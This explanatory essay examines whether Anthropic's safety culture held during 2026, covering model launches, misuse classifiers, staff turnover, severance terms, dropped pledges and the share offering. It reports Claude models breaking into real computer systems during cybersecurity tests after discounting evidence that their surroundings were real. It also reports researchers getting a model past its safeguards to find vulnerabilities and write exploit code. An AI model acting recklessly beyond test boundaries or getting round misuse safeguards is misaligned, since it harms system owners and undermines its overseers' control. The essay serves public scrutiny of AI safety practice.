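On 9 June, about a month after her talk, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. It also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, for the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

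Anthropic's reason for releasing it also differed from the one Amodei had given the students. The company said that its safeguards against misuse were now robust enough for a general release, not that the patching was complete. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request touches on cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

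Good safeguards may well be a more practical condition than patching all the world's important software, which could take years. But customers who heard Amodei's version of the condition in May could reasonably have expected to wait longer.

Anthropic seems to have used the extra time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests along with harmful ones, knowing this would annoy users. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal method of defeating the safeguards and did not find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

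Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

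Anthropic considers the problem minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the episode is better evidence that the government was cautious than that the company was hasty. But Anthropic was judging its own product. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests than the old one, which further inconvenienced ordinary customers.

Critics have suggested that holding back Mythos was mainly good marketing. In *Inside Anthropic*, the founders replied that it had hurt the company "enormously commercially". They also said the model had greatly sped up Anthropic's own research. Both can be true, because the company could lose sales while its researchers used a tool that most competitors did not have.

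The founders added that a company can hardly delay a model's release unless it is already in the lead. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, each week of delay loses the company more customers and does less to protect the public. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge earlier in 2026 to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company cited competitive pressure and the lack of regulation.

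## What evidence is there that the culture has held?

Amodei's own evidence comes from Anthropic's staff polls, and she quotes favorable answers from them in interviews. Anthropic does not appear to have published the questions, the results or the response rate, so outsiders cannot check her summary.

Polls like these also reach only the people who have stayed. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees lose faith in its approach to safety, and 80 of them resign. In the next poll, the unhappy share will be 20 of 920, or about 2%, down from 10%, and the culture will seem healthier. The low politics and high integrity that employees report are also mostly about how colleagues treat each other, and people who are honest and kind to one another can still release a model too early.

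### Who stays and who leaves

Outsiders can at least measure how many employees stay. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, put Anthropic's retention rate at 80% in its yearly report on tech hiring. Fortune (2025) compared this with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

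Accounts differ on whom the 80% covers. Fortune says they were hired over the previous two years. Jackson (2025), in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, says they joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later. Jackson's version makes more sense, since nobody can measure two-year retention for someone who started six months ago. But it also means the group was small, because Anthropic had only about 350 employees in February 2024. The figure probably covers fewer people than 7% of the staff at the time of the share offering. In a group of 200, the two-point lead over DeepMind would be four people.

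The ratios are more striking, but they may partly reflect the companies' sizes. If a company with 2,000 engineers and another with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other in a year, 40 people leave the larger company and 10 leave the smaller one. That is a ratio of 4 to 1 with no difference in loyalty.

SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) adds that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95% of those offered "go-to-market" jobs, such as sales. If the mission were the main attraction, one might expect researchers to accept more often than salespeople, though researchers probably had more offers to choose from.

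The bigger problem with all these figures is that employees also have a financial reason to stay. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave early. Suppose someone is due shares worth $1 million over four years, and the price rises tenfold. Leaving after two years would cost that person $5 million. A believer in the mission would probably stay, but so would a cynic, so the retention figures don't show which employees believe in the mission.

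The summer of 2025 was a better test, because Meta was making enormous offers to AI researchers. Dario Amodei refused to match them. According to OODA Loop, he said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. Some of them presumably put the mission first, but they also held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so staying may have turned out to have paid better.

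No comparable figure seems to exist for the thousands of people who have joined since. SignalFire (2026) found that overall tech hiring had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, which gives people at any company another reason to stay.

### What former and current staff say

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. "The world is in peril," he wrote, and not only from AI or bioweapons. Northeast Herald reports that he also reflected on how difficult it was to let values guide actions. That remark is fairly mild and could apply to most workplaces, but helping values guide actions is what a safety culture is supposed to do. VKTR notes that earlier that month another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, announced a move to OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left, to become its head of preparedness.

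Jacob Coxon was much blunter, writing on X in September that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the reporters, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

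*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, so money is unlikely to have been his motive. He was a good hire by the culture interview's test of integrity.

Two current employees publicly backed Coxon, speaking as individuals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%, according to Gilman (2026) in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising very capable AI systems, added that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed, and that competitive pressure keeps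 them building it.

Managers at most companies would not expect to keep their jobs after saying such things about their employer's product, so the episode supports Amodei's claim that people at Anthropic disagree openly. It is less reassuring about what the disagreement achieves, because staff seem free to discuss the danger but not to slow down because of it.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains how a sincere culture could produce that result. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with choosing altruistic employees and leaders, but argues that their altruism creates a trap. If they believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead becomes a moral cause. A safety measure that might let OpenAI catch up then looks harmful,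 so it needs a very strong justification. Staff also have a reason to think badly of competitors, since a more trustworthy OpenAI would weaken the argument for racing against it.

Zarkesh did not see the extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving, because colleagues were intelligent, well-intentioned and shared many of the same biases. If that is right, mission alignment can weaken safety decisions, and a better culture interview would not help, since the most sincere people are the most susceptible to this reasoning. This is one person's view, and Zarkesh formed much of it during three months of conversations with AI safety people, journalists and employees of other AI companies, who have their own biases.

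In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his junior job at the company in 2022 and 2023, when it was small. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and told him that all the co-founders had done so. He warns that he is writing from memory, that he remembers the emotionally intense moments best, and that he has respected the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

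Similar cautions apply to most accounts by former staff. People with a grievance write more open letters than contented people do, which makes the company look worse. But confidentiality makes it look better by keeping some criticism private.

### The dispute over severance agreements

In 2024, while critics were attacking OpenAI for restricting what former employees could say, Anthropic admitted that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms, which bar people from criticising the company, into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the admission on the web forum LessWrong, saying that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Nobody had ever risked losing vested equity for criticising Anthropic.

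McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic replied that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements the critic had seen plainly forbade mentioning them. According to a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, Anthropic did not deny ever having offered confidential agreements, and everyone was now free to talk about having signed one.

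Anthropic prizes direct disagreement, but it had been asking some departing employees not to voice theirs. It changed the practice and publicly called it a mistake. Still, silence from people who left before the summer of 2024 is poor evidence that they were happy.

### Press accounts of the company from inside

Most reporting on Anthropic's internal culture is about Dario Amodei's leadership and has little on his sister, Daniela. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, including current and former employees, for a November 2026 article. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes long extracts from it.

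The Post describes a tight-knit staff who feel they are working on the world's most urgent problems. They treat several of the chief executive's beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that Claude might be conscious. One former employee summed up the attitude as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Zarkesh makes a similar argument more sympathetically.

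The article also supports one of Daniela Amodei's claims. An archived careers page from May 2022 mentions the culture interview, so the interview goes back at least to the company's second year. A hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate by text that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

Some of the Post's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from the company. That fits badly with a culture where people are supposed to raise disagreements openly, although talking to a newspaper is much riskier than talking to a colleague.

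The Information, a technology news site, published a long profile of Dario Amodei in August 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation, quotes an investor who finds him more like a religious leader than a chief executive. It also says he seldom listens to advice from outside his inner circle. Another Chinese account of the profile, 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), reports that he leaves pay, organisational structure and personnel changes almost entirely to his sister Daniela. If so, she has real power over who joins the company and what it rewards, while most of the beliefs the journalists describe come from him.

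Nolan comes closest to testing whether the culture has held. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, all anonymous, told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company still held to its original vision of AI, with safety and people at its centre. The five accounts show that some insiders saw a problem, but not how common it was.

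Former employees also described the company's founding to Nolan less tactfully than Amodei does. Several said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

### When commitments became expensive

What the company does when safety costs it something is better evidence than what anyone says about it. The record for 2026 is mixed.

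One of Zarkesh's examples of retreat is the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, citing competition. That argument is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. But the founders knew about competition when they made the promise. A commitment to stop only matters when competitors give you a reason to continue, so Anthropic dropped it in roughly the situation where it would have mattered.

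Zarkesh's second example is zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models. Such records can help the company spot misuse. Anthropic decided to drop the arrangement but later reversed the decision, and Zarkesh counts the reversal as abandoning a safety policy because of competition. Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data retention problems while discussing Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Daniela Amodei argues that cautious business customers reward safety, but in this case some of them apparently wanted privacy more than safety.

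On the other side, in a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

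This is hard to explain as marketing, since Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away. But the limit it defended seems narrower than the one Amodei gave a student in 2024, when she said an institution could not use Claude for weapons.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". It brought in outside evaluators to work inside the company, delayed the start of training for its next frontier model, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced the pause in general releases. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the securities filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the company has done more than he expected.

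Anthropic has given up a rule about pausing and then slowed down anyway. Its leaders can end a voluntary pause if they change their minds, which a written rule would prevent, so the company's safety depends more on its culture than it did in 2023.

### Incidents during testing and the August risk report

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributed them to both the test setup and the models' behaviour. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned. It found no attempt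 by the models to hide what they had done.

The misconfiguration counts against Anthropic, because a safety culture should make it routine to set up test environments carefully and correctly, but the company deserves credit for publishing the incidents and criticising its own models. OpenAI's similar announcement and Anthropic's first one came about a week apart, MPR News reports, and both companies paused some tests to add monitoring and safeguards. The incidents therefore do little to show that Anthropic's culture made it safer than its main competitor.

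The dispute over the August risk report is more worrying because it concerns what the company told the public. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in November and concluded that it had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of that speed-up.

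Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

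The understatement may have been an honest methodological mistake, but Amodei wants colleagues to raise problems early, and this correction came from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)", which seems a fair description of this episode.

### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, at $83 a share. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the offering, so most employees' wealth presumably still depends on the share price. An employee who argues for delaying a model is now also arguing, in a small way, against their colleagues' financial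 interests.

Daniela Amodei joked at the Nasdaq ceremony that some people call Anthropic "weird", and stressed that its "safety-first" culture sets it apart from other technology companies. That day in San Francisco, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously as they stood outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The spokesperson answered that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety and had tried to prove that a careful developer can also do well in business.

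Anthropic said in its prospectus that it would issue staff other than the founders a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that staff and founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the mission, then the culture interview helps determine who holds that power.

Readers of the filing disagree about how candid it is. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a worry the company admits exists within its own organisation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, because lawyers put long lists of risks into a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, and these lists do not commit anyone to giving up revenue.

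Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline. This risk bears directly on culture because Amodei's methods of interviewing, giving feedback and arguing in the open are designed for people, and will apply to less of the safety research as Claude takes over more of it.
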